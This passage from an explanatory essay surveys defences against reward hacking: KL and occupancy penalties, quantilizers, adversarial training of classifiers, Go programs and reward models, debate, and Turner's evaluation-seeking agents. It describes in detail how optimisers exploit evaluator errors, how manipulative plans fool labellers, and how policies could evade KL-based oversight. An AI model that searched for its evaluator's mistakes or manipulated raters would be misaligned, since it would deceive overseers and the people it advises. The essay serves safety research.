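But someone has to know the correlation with *true* value, and rare disasters can change it drastically. If the manipulative plans were worth −1,000 instead of −10, *r* would fall from 0.7 to about 0.01. An audit of 1,000 random plans would include no manipulative plans about 90% of the time, and its estimate of *r* would then still be 0.7.

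### Regulating where the system ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty measures. The usual penalty for language models compares the choices that two policies make in a given situation. Theirs compares the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there.

Small changes in a policy's choices can add up to large changes in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the score put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its choices, but drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A proof shows that almost all penalties based only on choices fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

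Their experiments covered five tasks. The table shows the true reward for four of them. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
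| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The tomato task comes closest to deception. A robot could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looked watered. Without a penalty, the true reward fell to less than half that of the base policy, but with the chi-squared penalty it stayed well above the base policy's. Caution can also sacrifice a lot of performance. In the pandemic task, even the best penalised policy did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

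The fifth task was ordinary chatbot training, in which a model writes one answer to one prompt. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in that setting, and chi-squared did slightly better than KL, at 16.94 against 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between penalizing choices and penalizing situations to matter more as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. A system could also gradually change someone in those settings.

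### Scoring a plan by its lower bound

Another method leaves the search free and makes the score pessimistic. Suppose that every plan *p* has a lower bound *L*(*p*) that never exceeds its true value. A planner picks the plan *w* with the highest bound. If *b* is the truly best plan, then

*v*(*w*) ≥ *L*(*w*) ≥ *L*(*b*).

The loss from choosing *w* instead of *b* is therefore at most *v*(*b*) − *L*(*b*), which is the uncertainty about the best plan alone. As long as the bounds hold, even very wide bounds on the other plans don't increase this maximum loss.

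For example, a planner might estimate that a familiar plan is worth 5, give or take 1, and a strange one 9, give or take 7. The lower bounds are 4 and 2, so the planner chooses the familiar plan. If both estimates were correct, caution made the planner lose four points of value.

The difficulty is finding a bound that holds. Brandon Trabucco, Aviral Kumar and two colleagues proposed a method for engineering design in 2021, called conservative objective models. A designer may have records of how well many proteins, materials or robot bodies performed, but no chance to test new ones. Searching for the design that a learned model rates highest tends to produce adversarial examples. Their method runs such a search during training, starting from recorded designs, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

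prediction error + α × (average score of the designs found − average score of the recorded designs).

The second term lowers scores wherever the search goes beyond the records, and a larger α makes the model more pessimistic. The method doesn't require anyone to test the designs it finds. It lowers the scores of excellent new designs as well as worthless ones, unless the records support a high score.

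A reward model's judgement can be more robust for one unfamiliar answer than for another, so applying the same caution to all of them wastes information. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure this robustness separately for each answer. In their training method, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

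The smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the advantage's sign has size Δ = |*A*|/*D*, where *A* is the advantage and *D* is the distance between the reward model's internal representation of the answer and the group's average representation. During training, the method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of error to guard against.

Two answers might each score one point above average, with distances of 2 and 10. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the first answer keeps 60% of its influence and the second gets a weight of −1. Training therefore makes the second answer less probable despite its good score.

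Ono and colleagues tested the method with separate gold evaluators. The table shows how often answers beat human-written ones.

| | Summaries, 1 billion parameters | Summaries, 1.5 billion | Instructions, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
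| Worst case within a confidence region | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

Sign robustness helped most with the smallest reward model and with few comparisons. In the middle column, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did better, reaching 78.3%. Sign robustness also still needed the KL penalty, since quality collapsed when the penalty's weight, β, was reduced to 0.001.

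These methods guard against gaps in the reward model's training data, which may not be the problem with a manipulative plan. If raters consistently reward flattery in the training data, the model can rate a flattering answer above others by a wide margin, and Δ will be large. A lower bound calculated from ratings has the same weakness, and more ratings from deceived people would raise the bound.

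### Drawing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It ranks the plans in a base distribution by score, then draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the plans' base probabilities. With *q* = 0.01, it draws from the best-scoring 1%.

The guarantee has a short proof. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*. Drawing only from them multiplies the probability of each by 1/*q* and reduces that of every other plan to zero. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as probable as it was, and adding up over all the bad plans gives

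*P*_q(bad) ≤ *P*₀(bad)/*q*.

The same argument limits the average of any measure of harm that is never negative. The limit holds for any scores, even ones chosen by an adversary. If one base plan in 10,000 is manipulative and *q* is 0.01, the chance of choosing a manipulative plan is at most 1%.

In the toy case every manipulative plan scores near the top, so the risk reaches this limit.

| *q* | Risk of a manipulative plan | Average true value |
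|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −10 |

Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar safeguard. Its density at percentile *u*, *n·uⁿ⁻¹*, never exceeds *n*, so no plan becomes more than *n* times as probable. The best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of answers at random. Its density is (μ*u* + 1)exp(μ(*u* − 1)), which never exceeds μ + 1, the average number of answers. When scores are expressed as percentiles, the variant also comes within about 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for its average score.

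### When the base distribution contains manipulation

A quantilizer's risk depends on how often its base distribution produces bad plans, and people manipulate one another quite often. If one plan in 100 is manipulative, the upper limit on the chance that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks a manipulative plan is 100%, which is no protection. KL and chi-squared penalties have the same problem, because they penalize answers that the base distribution seldom produces, and a language model trained on a lot of advertising will easily produce a sales pitch.

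These methods therefore protect best against manipulation that no person would attempt. The long sequence of commands that Turner and Baker imagined, which would disable even very careful evaluators, is so improbable in human writing that making it 100 times more probable would hardly matter. The methods protect less well against flattery, selective quotation and false urgency, which are ordinary human behaviour. Societies already live with these tactics, but a search that favours approval could make them many times more common.

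Developers could build the base distribution from the work of people who have been careful to give honest advice. The better the developers are at recognising dishonest advice, the more this would lower the starting risk. The hardest dishonest advice to remove would be the advice that also deceives the developers.

### Small steps that add up

A quantilizer can choose a whole plan at once or choose each step separately. Suppose an adviser works step by step, picking each day's remark at random from the more persuasive half of what an honest colleague might say. No single remark is more than twice as probable as it would be from the colleague, but over 20 days a particular sequence of remarks can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable. The adviser can therefore carry out a campaign that the colleague almost never would, using remarks that each look normal.

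Applying the limit to the whole 20-day plan avoids this but leaves little room for improvement each day. With *q* = 0.01 spread evenly over 20 days, the system can discard only about the worst 21% of options each day.

Penalties on a policy's total KL divergence have a subtler weakness, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell describe in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). In practice the base distribution is a prediction of what trusted people would do, and a good predictor stays uncertain about situations it has never seen. Suppose a trusted adviser has been honest on all 1,000 occasions so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, still gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 that the next remark will be dishonest. A policy that makes the dishonest remark with certainty adds only about 7 nats to its total KL divergence.

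A capable system could exploit this uncertainty by steering into unfamiliar situations, where the predictor can rule out little, so unusual behaviour incurs only a small penalty. Cohen and his colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor. They also trained a language model and found behaviour that makes the theory plausibly relevant, but they say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Their alternative, which is so far theoretical, allows only actions that the trusted person *might* take. It requires a predictor that can detect its own uncertainty and become more cautious in response.

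### The price, and who sets it

The quantilizer's inequality restricts good and bad plans equally. If the base distribution contains an excellent bridge design once in a million plans, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000 tries. In the toy case, the best setting is about *q* = 0.005, which gives an average true value of 1.8, compared with 3.4 for a search over a million plans with no manipulative ones among them. The remaining risk also builds up with use. If the risk is 1% per decision, the chance of at least one manipulative plan in 100 independent decisions is 63%.

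Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the method's settings, and the experiments give little help in choosing them without a reliable measure of quality. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Ono and colleagues used the gold evaluator to choose the settings for every method. Huang and colleagues prove that a single best β exists for a common case but say it is unclear how to find it from data. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure looks for the number of answers at which true quality peaks, but it needs true scores for a sample of answers.

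This is a practical problem for modelling error, since a developer can pay careful people to rate a sample, but it is more serious for manipulative plans. If one plan in 1,000 were manipulative instead of one in 10,000, *q* = 0.005 would carry a 20% risk of choosing a manipulative plan, and the average true value would fall below zero. Inspectors would have to read thousands of plans and recognise the manipulative ones to tell which rate was correct. If those plans deceived them, they would see the best results at the smallest *q* and so remove the restraint in the cases that most needed it.

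## Does adversarial training make the evaluator reliable?

Penalties and limited search reduce the harm that an approval model's mistakes can do, but they don't correct the mistakes. Adversarial training is meant to do that. Developers search for plans that the model overrates, label them correctly, retrain the model on them, and search again. This has made reward models harder to exploit, but in the longest-running experiments, new searches kept finding new mistakes. Manipulative plans add a further difficulty, because somebody has to recognise that a plan is bad before the model can learn to rate it correctly.

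### When could the loop stop?

Waiting for mistakes to turn up in random tests takes too long. Suppose a developer starts with no idea how often a model fails, so that every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, and then sees no failures in *n* random tests. The chance of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is

*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After 50,000 clean tests, the formula gives about a 9% chance of at least one failure in the next 5,000 uses and a more than 99.9% chance in the next 100 million. A developer with good reasons for confidence would start from a more optimistic prior and get lower figures. But the formula also assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, and a planner that searches for high scores will choose unusual inputs.

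Searching for mistakes finds them sooner. For the loop to end with a reliable evaluator, though, four conditions have to hold:

- The search finds every kind of overrated plan that a later planner could find.
- The labels are correct.
- Retraining corrects the whole kind of mistake and not just the examples found.
- Retraining doesn't create new mistakes as fast as it removes old ones.

If a model makes 40 kinds of mistake and each round of adversarial training removes two, the training finishes after 20 rounds. If each round also creates one new kind, it takes 40 rounds, and if each round creates two, it never finishes.

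Developers can't count an evaluator's remaining mistakes, and when a search stops finding new ones, the search may have been too weak. Researchers therefore often measure how much time or computing power it takes to find the next mistake. An evaluator may be safe enough if this is more than any planner using it has available, but the planner may have far more computing power than the search that tested the evaluator.

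### Injuries in fan fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early version of this loop in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model added one sentence to excerpts of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed in the first round, another language model paraphrased them in the second, and contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes in the third.

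Finding a new mistake became about twice as hard. Contractors took 26 minutes on average with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. On ordinary text, the training made no measurable difference. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and the later ones missed 2 or 3. (All of them used such a strict threshold that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.)

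Four months later, Ziegler published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his forum name, dmz (2022). He regretted that the team's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, such as a hint that somebody had come to harm the day before, so the training data included few blatant injuries that the classifier had missed.

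Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Such a classifier would do better against the same attackers without getting better at recognising injuries in general, and a new attacker with a different style could still fool it.

### Go programs that stayed beatable

Go provides a longer record without labelling errors, because the rules determine who has won. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker played poor Go, and human amateurs could beat it, but it exploited one weakness in KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically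 estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these. Later versions won nearly every game against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the test against newer versions and tried two defences of their own. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and for the other, they built a new program on a different type of neural network. The table includes the number of search steps the defending program used per move, which indicates how long it spent choosing each move.

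| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | A new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
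| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The newly trained attacker in the sixth row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps per move, so the nine rounds of adversarial training had helped somewhat.

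The ring attacks look much alike to a human player, and novices can easily learn to avoid them. The programs learned to handle the variations they had encountered, but not the ring attack in general. The labels were perfect, so the training loop must have failed for other reasons. The main one seems to be that each repair was too narrow. Another is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them in the nine-round experiment, which limited how many the defender could learn from.

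Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favour the defender, because each turn allows only a limited number of legal moves and the programs are superhuman. An approval model that reads free text must handle far more possible inputs. But Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could take too much compute to be practical. Both possibilities depend on more efficient ways to produce varied attacks.

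### Hardened reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to reward models. They trained a language model, the adversary, to write answers that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. They then asked people and two other language models whether the target had scored a worse answer above a better one.

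| Target reward model | People agreed | DeepSeek-R1 agreed | Llama 405B agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The smallest target gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the medium-sized one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

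Bukharin and colleagues retrained reward models with 8 billion parameters after adding about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an adversarial one. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. Policies trained against the retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. In a test with a gold evaluator, peak quality was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that quality declined later and less. The process took three times as much computing power as ordinary training. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

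The failed attack in the third round is encouraging, but it came from the same kind of adversary that had supplied the training data. In Go, defenders also learned to beat the attackers they had trained against but still lost to new ones.

The method labels the 1,000 pairs automatically, assuming that an answer is bad if the target scores it highly and the second reward model scores it very low. Among ordinary answers, disagreement between the two models was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05). Among adversarial answers the correlation was −0.70, so the assumption was reasonable there. But as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, their method can miss errors that both reward models share.

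The assumption can also produce a wrong label when the second model is wrong. Suppose the target has learned from surveyors' reports and gives a sound but ugly house a 7, while the second model has learned from casual visitors and gives it a 2. The adversary would treat the target's 7 as a mistake, and retraining would make the target undervalue the house.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, get their labels another way, without anyone having to judge whether the content is good. They study reward models and the models that search engines use to rank documents. They alter a text in a way that shouldn't improve it, for example by misspelling words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalise the model if the altered version scores higher than the original.

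Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against another, so Tamber and colleagues combined four types of training. In a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the share of inserted sentences that raised an answer's score fell from 2.3% to 0.03%. Misspellings and similar simple edits lifted 63% of worse answers above better ones, down from 93%. Plausible word substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time, but took 83 editing steps on average instead of 49. No method gave complete protection against any type of attack.

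They also trained policies with 8 billion parameters against ordinary and hardened reward models. Those trained against hardened models drifted less from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. A language-model judge preferred their answers to those of the other policies by a modest but statistically significant margin. With moderate hardening, they won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% under the weaker of two KL penalties, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% under the stronger one. Stronger hardening brought no significant further gain.

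These results suggest that adversarial training is worth doing for ordinary reward models. Almost any reader would notice the mistakes it corrected, such as high scores for gibberish or misspelt text.

### Would a larger or slower evaluator resist better?

Larger models understand more, and models that reason for longer can check their initial answers. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to avoid many of their small classifier's failures, but they expected the overall problem to remain much the same, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

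When Ziegler published the story about the exploding eyes, a reader tried it on GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text sentence by sentence. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because they had found the example by attacking a different model. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long it took to find a failure.

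In the experiments below, larger size or more thinking time did not stop direct attacks on evaluators and at best made them harder. Bukharin and colleagues' adversary fooled a reward model with 340 billion parameters about as often as one with 70 billion, although the two also differed in their training. KataGo became harder to beat when it searched for longer, but it still lost 72% of 50 games to the ring attack when it used 10 million search steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The policies trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues still fooled judges that reasoned.

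### A plan that the labeller approves

Labelling is hardest for manipulative plans. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that, during training, some oversight process can detect a catastrophe in any new example. They chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them. If a manipulative plan also convinces the labeller, the training loop records it as good.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the size of the effect. Suppose labellers compare an honest plan with a manipulative one, and a share *d* of them choose the honest one. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will give the honest plan a lead of

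log(*d* / (1 − *d*)).

If 90% of labellers detect the manipulation, the honest plan leads by 2.2 points, and if 60% do, it leads by 0.4. If 40% do, the manipulative plan leads by 0.4. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change which plan is ahead. On one task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators of the trained model's answers were wrong more than half the time, so retraining a reward model on their verdicts would have taught it more errors than corrections.

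The loop also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose a search finds 100 overrated plans, of which 60 are gibberish, 30 are crude attempts at manipulation and 10 are manipulative but subtle enough to convince the labellers. If retraining works perfectly on the first two groups, the evaluator will overrate only the last 10. But these are all manipulative plans that people approve, and the labellers have confirmed their high scores. The next search will select one of them unless an honest plan scores higher.

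Cautious labelling helps with some plans. Redwood's labellers could answer "unsure", and the team counted those answers as injuries. The same rule would penalise a plan that left the reader unsure, but skilful manipulation often works by making the reader feel certain.

The person who writes an attack may know more about it than the labeller does. Redwood's contractors set out to describe injuries, so they knew what each example was supposed to contain. Developers could likewise ask people or language models to write deceptive plans, and label them deceptive even if no reader could tell. An approval model trained on these plans might learn to recognise signs of deception that readers miss. This would work only if the invented plans resembled those that a search finds, and Redwood's experience suggests that a model may learn the writers' style instead.

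### Labels given later

People eventually discover some deceptions. The estate agent's client will find the damp by winter and lower his rating. If developers wait for that second rating, they can train the approval model on his better-informed judgement.

Hindsight can help even if it reveals only some deceptions. Suppose 40% of labellers recognise at once that a plan is deceptive, and half of the others discover the problem within a year. The share who prefer the honest plan rises from 40% to 70%, and its fitted score goes from 0.4 points below the deceptive plan's to 0.8 points above it.

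The method assumes that the harm becomes visible, that the person connects it with the plan, and that the plan hasn't changed the person's standards. For example, Claude's users gave low ratings after noticing that its advice had turned out badly, but not when they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

Waiting to see a plan's results can also take too long, since a pension plan may take thirty years to fail and an approval model needs its next labels within weeks. If a plan did irreversible damage, the correct label would arrive only afterward. Labeling in hindsight therefore works much better for small, repeated decisions with visible results, such as purchases and bookings, than for the long plans that would give a system the most time to change someone.

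### Help for the labeller

An AI system could help the labeller find what is hidden in a plan. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and try to find flaws in each other's arguments, and a person judges the debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system, and combines their answers. Someone who couldn't check a hospital proposal alone might ask one copy to compare its costs with those of similar hospitals and another to look for figures that appear only in the appendix.

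Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges gave the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy, which suggests that the right answer was easier to argue for than the wrong one. But each question had a right answer in the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A debate about whether someone should leave a job or change their politics involves few facts that can be settled as clearly.

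Debate assumes that exposing a deception is easier than constructing one. This often seems true of lies about facts, since a single genuine document can refute a long argument. It is less clear for manipulation that relies on true statements, such as frightening a friend with accurate reports of plane crashes. The opposing system could point out that the reports are unrepresentative, but this would help only if the friend gave that dry remark more weight than the vivid stories.

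Amplification assumes that the person can divide the question so that any harmful feature is visible in at least one part. Each step of a plan may look acceptable to the copy that checks it, even if the steps together make the person dependent on the system. The copies may also share a weakness, in which case they will all approve the same misleading passage.

Language models can be poor assistants even for obvious faults. Llama 405B agreed in only 24% of cases that the 70-billion-parameter reward model had preferred a worse answer, while people agreed in 83%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may also fool the language models that judge them. (Their procedure required each model to give the same verdict with the answers in either order, which probably lowered its figures somewhat.)

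An assisted labeller doesn't have to be perfect, since the fitted score favours the honest plan whenever more than half the labels do. But most labels have to favour the honest plan for each kind of manipulation the search can reach. An assistant that raises average accuracy from 60% to 95% may still leave one kind that convinces most labellers, and a strong search will concentrate on that kind.

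### Describing bad plans instead of writing them

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce during training. Suppose a system behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody has factorised. No adversary could write that input, but it could describe it as "any text that contains the factors". Paul Christiano therefore suggested having the adversary describe a category of inputs instead of producing an example. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in 2019 under the name relaxed adversarial training.

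In Hubinger's version, an adversary proposes a category, and an overseer with AI assistance estimates two probabilities. The penalty on the model is their product:

P(an input in use falls in the category) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it does).

For an approval model, the category might be plans whose main downside doesn't appear in the part people read, and the unacceptable behaviour would be giving such a plan a high score. If one plan in 1,000 belonged to the category and the model gave 30% of those a high score, the penalty would be 0.0003. The model would then be trained to reduce that penalty.

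This helps with manipulative plans because people can judge a type of manipulation without being exposed to an example of it. For instance, they can calmly agree that hiding a plan's main drawback is wrong without first reading a persuasive proposal that does it.

The first probability is harder to estimate than it looks because the category may be rare among ordinary plans but very common among the plans a search selects, as in the toy case. The overseer would therefore have to predict which plans the planner will select, not just which plans people usually write.

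To estimate the second probability, the overseer has to know how the model would score plans that nobody has written. Hubinger's proposal relies on tools that reveal how a model reaches its outputs, and he considers progress on them the main requirement. The approval model must also learn to recognize plans in the category, because a rule against hidden downsides doesn't stop a plan whose downsides the model fails to find.

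One of the four types of training that Tamber and colleagues tested was a related but much simpler method, which alters the numbers that represent words inside a model and so doesn't require new text. On its own, it made the reward model somewhat harder to fool with misspellings and word substitutions, but it didn't reliably protect the models they tested against inserted sentences. The method made small changes to how existing texts were represented, whereas Hubinger's categories could describe plans unlike any in the training data.

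Readers of Hubinger's proposal objected that training a model to pass the overseer's check could produce a model that only appears acceptable, making its remaining faults harder to detect. Hubinger accepted that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped that the check would only have to work before a model became capable of deliberate deception, so that developers would face an ordinary overfitting problem. An approval model that merely predicts ratings may never become deliberately deceptive. But overfitting is enough to leave a manipulative plan with a high score, and the planner that uses the model can find that plan.

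## Would a system that understands human intent still look for its evaluator's errors?

An evaluator's errors do harm only if a system uses them. The assumption so far has been that it will, because it selects whatever scores highest. A system that understood what people meant the score to measure might act on that understanding instead of using the errors. This depends on how well it can judge what people want and whether it acts on that judgement.

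### Good judgement in ordinary cases

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already solved much of value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers had described this problem and warned that AI systems will be very hard to align with human goals. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because it usually answers ethical questions reasonably, about as well as an average person, and developers can read and use its answers. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human welfare.

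Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the difficulty lies in shaping what the system pursues. Barnett answered that he hadn't accused anyone of expecting such trouble, and much of the discussion that followed was about who had said what. In the abstract of an early version, Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* warns that human intentions may fit poorly with a formal specification, which supports Barnett's reading. Soares pointed to a sentence in the paper's abstract saying that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Both problems can exist together, but getting a machine to act on the intentions it understands matters more here.

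Bensinger gave a reason to expect understanding to come more easily than the right aims. Training will correct a system's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions. But a system that is indifferent to human welfare can predict chemistry just as well as one that isn't, so training on predictions won't correct its aims. Training on people's ratings does affect how a system behaves, but it discourages only the behaviour that raters mark down.

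He also doubted that a good source of moral judgements solves much by itself. A very short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, but nobody thinks this would make a powerful AI system safe. Another participant objected that the person would be slower and less intelligent than the system and wouldn't know the context, while a language model inside the system could follow every step of its reasoning. That is a real advantage, but the system still has to act on the model's judgements instead of looking for plans that the model misjudges.

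Soares added that ordinary cases are easy. If a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre, almost anyone knows to call an ambulance, and so does GPT-4. Soares thought the hard part was identifying aims that remain good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can. Barnett thought this understated the abilities of GPT-4, which can discuss much subtler moral questions, and he asked Soares to predict something that people could do but the next models couldn't. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with the idea of having a superintelligent machine work out what people would want on reflection.

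Barnett's evidence is about average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would overrate the plan that a strong search selects.

Soares recalled an example of Yudkowsky's in which people are the weak point. A system is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It could test this by building something that looks good to people but isn't. If they rated it highly, the system would conclude that its goal was the thumbs-up.

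A year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, many people worried that an AI system would follow a flawed goal to the letter, for example by doing terrible damage because somebody told it to make as many paperclips as possible. Language models usually do what the user meant. This is better evidence than correct answers to moral questions, because it concerns what the models do. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the original discussion, accepted that current models do care about our preferences in some sense. He wanted to know whether they would still do so under much more optimisation, whether they also care about other things, and whether they have learned to serve people or just to maximise approval.

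### The evaluation-child and the value-child

Turner, who coined the term "grader-optimizer" for an evaluation-seeking agent, explained the difference in 2022 with a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care intensely about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him the evaluation-child. Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case he is the value-child.

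At first, both boys work hard. But as the evaluation-child gets smarter, he builds a more detailed model of his mother and looks for plans that it rates highly. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that keep her son near the teacher. Later, the boy might discover that drawing strange symbols on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He would then draw them. He hasn't tampered with his mother, who need never see the symbols, and he has done what she made him care about.

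The value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work. In Turner's account of the boy's first day at school, his friends start talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays with them, he will daydream through his maths class. So he asks another boy about a homework problem and walks away. He thinks about his own future thoughts, notices which ones would make him work less, and avoids them, without ever trying to find the plan he himself would rate highest.

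Turner uses the same reasoning to explain why such an agent would avoid its own errors. An agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking can predict that searching for plans that trick it into expecting diamonds will not produce many diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make them. It may still come across a plan that it overrates, but it does not want to find one. An evaluation-seeking agent does, because an error in its favour serves its goal as well as a real diamond would.

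Considering several plans and choosing the one that seems best doesn't make someone evaluation-seeking. Turner illustrates this with two versions of Bill. The first has had his diamonds stolen and quickly compares ways to get them back. The second wants only to *believe* that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. Both evaluate plans, but only the second treats a favourable evaluation as the goal.

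Turner also thinks values need not be exact. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, he expects both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas an agent that wanted a high estimate of the number of diamonds would not. He describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who loves sweets has thousands of these influences. If one disappeared, so that they no longer salivated on hearing the word "candy", they would still buy sweets.

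The value-child can still make bad mistakes. A reader suggested that he might learn a little neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration, and Turner agreed that this could happen. Turner also described how one value can distort the way a person applies another. Somebody who wants a golden laptop may tell himself that buying it will help the economy, so that he also favors the purchase out of concern for others. Turner expects agents to do this less as they become more intelligent.

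Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent than the agent. These are personal estimates, not the results of a calculation. He concluded that developers should stop trying to build agents that aim for high evaluations, since one part of such a system works to trick another part, which works to avoid being tricked. (He made an exception for agents with only a few possible actions, because an evaluator can check those much more easily than three-paragraph proposals.)

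### Can instilled values be wrong too?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the danger Turner described was real but thought the comparison was unfair, because Turner had compared an imperfect evaluator with a child whose values were already right. Shah asked how the mother would avoid producing an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things and so would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks.

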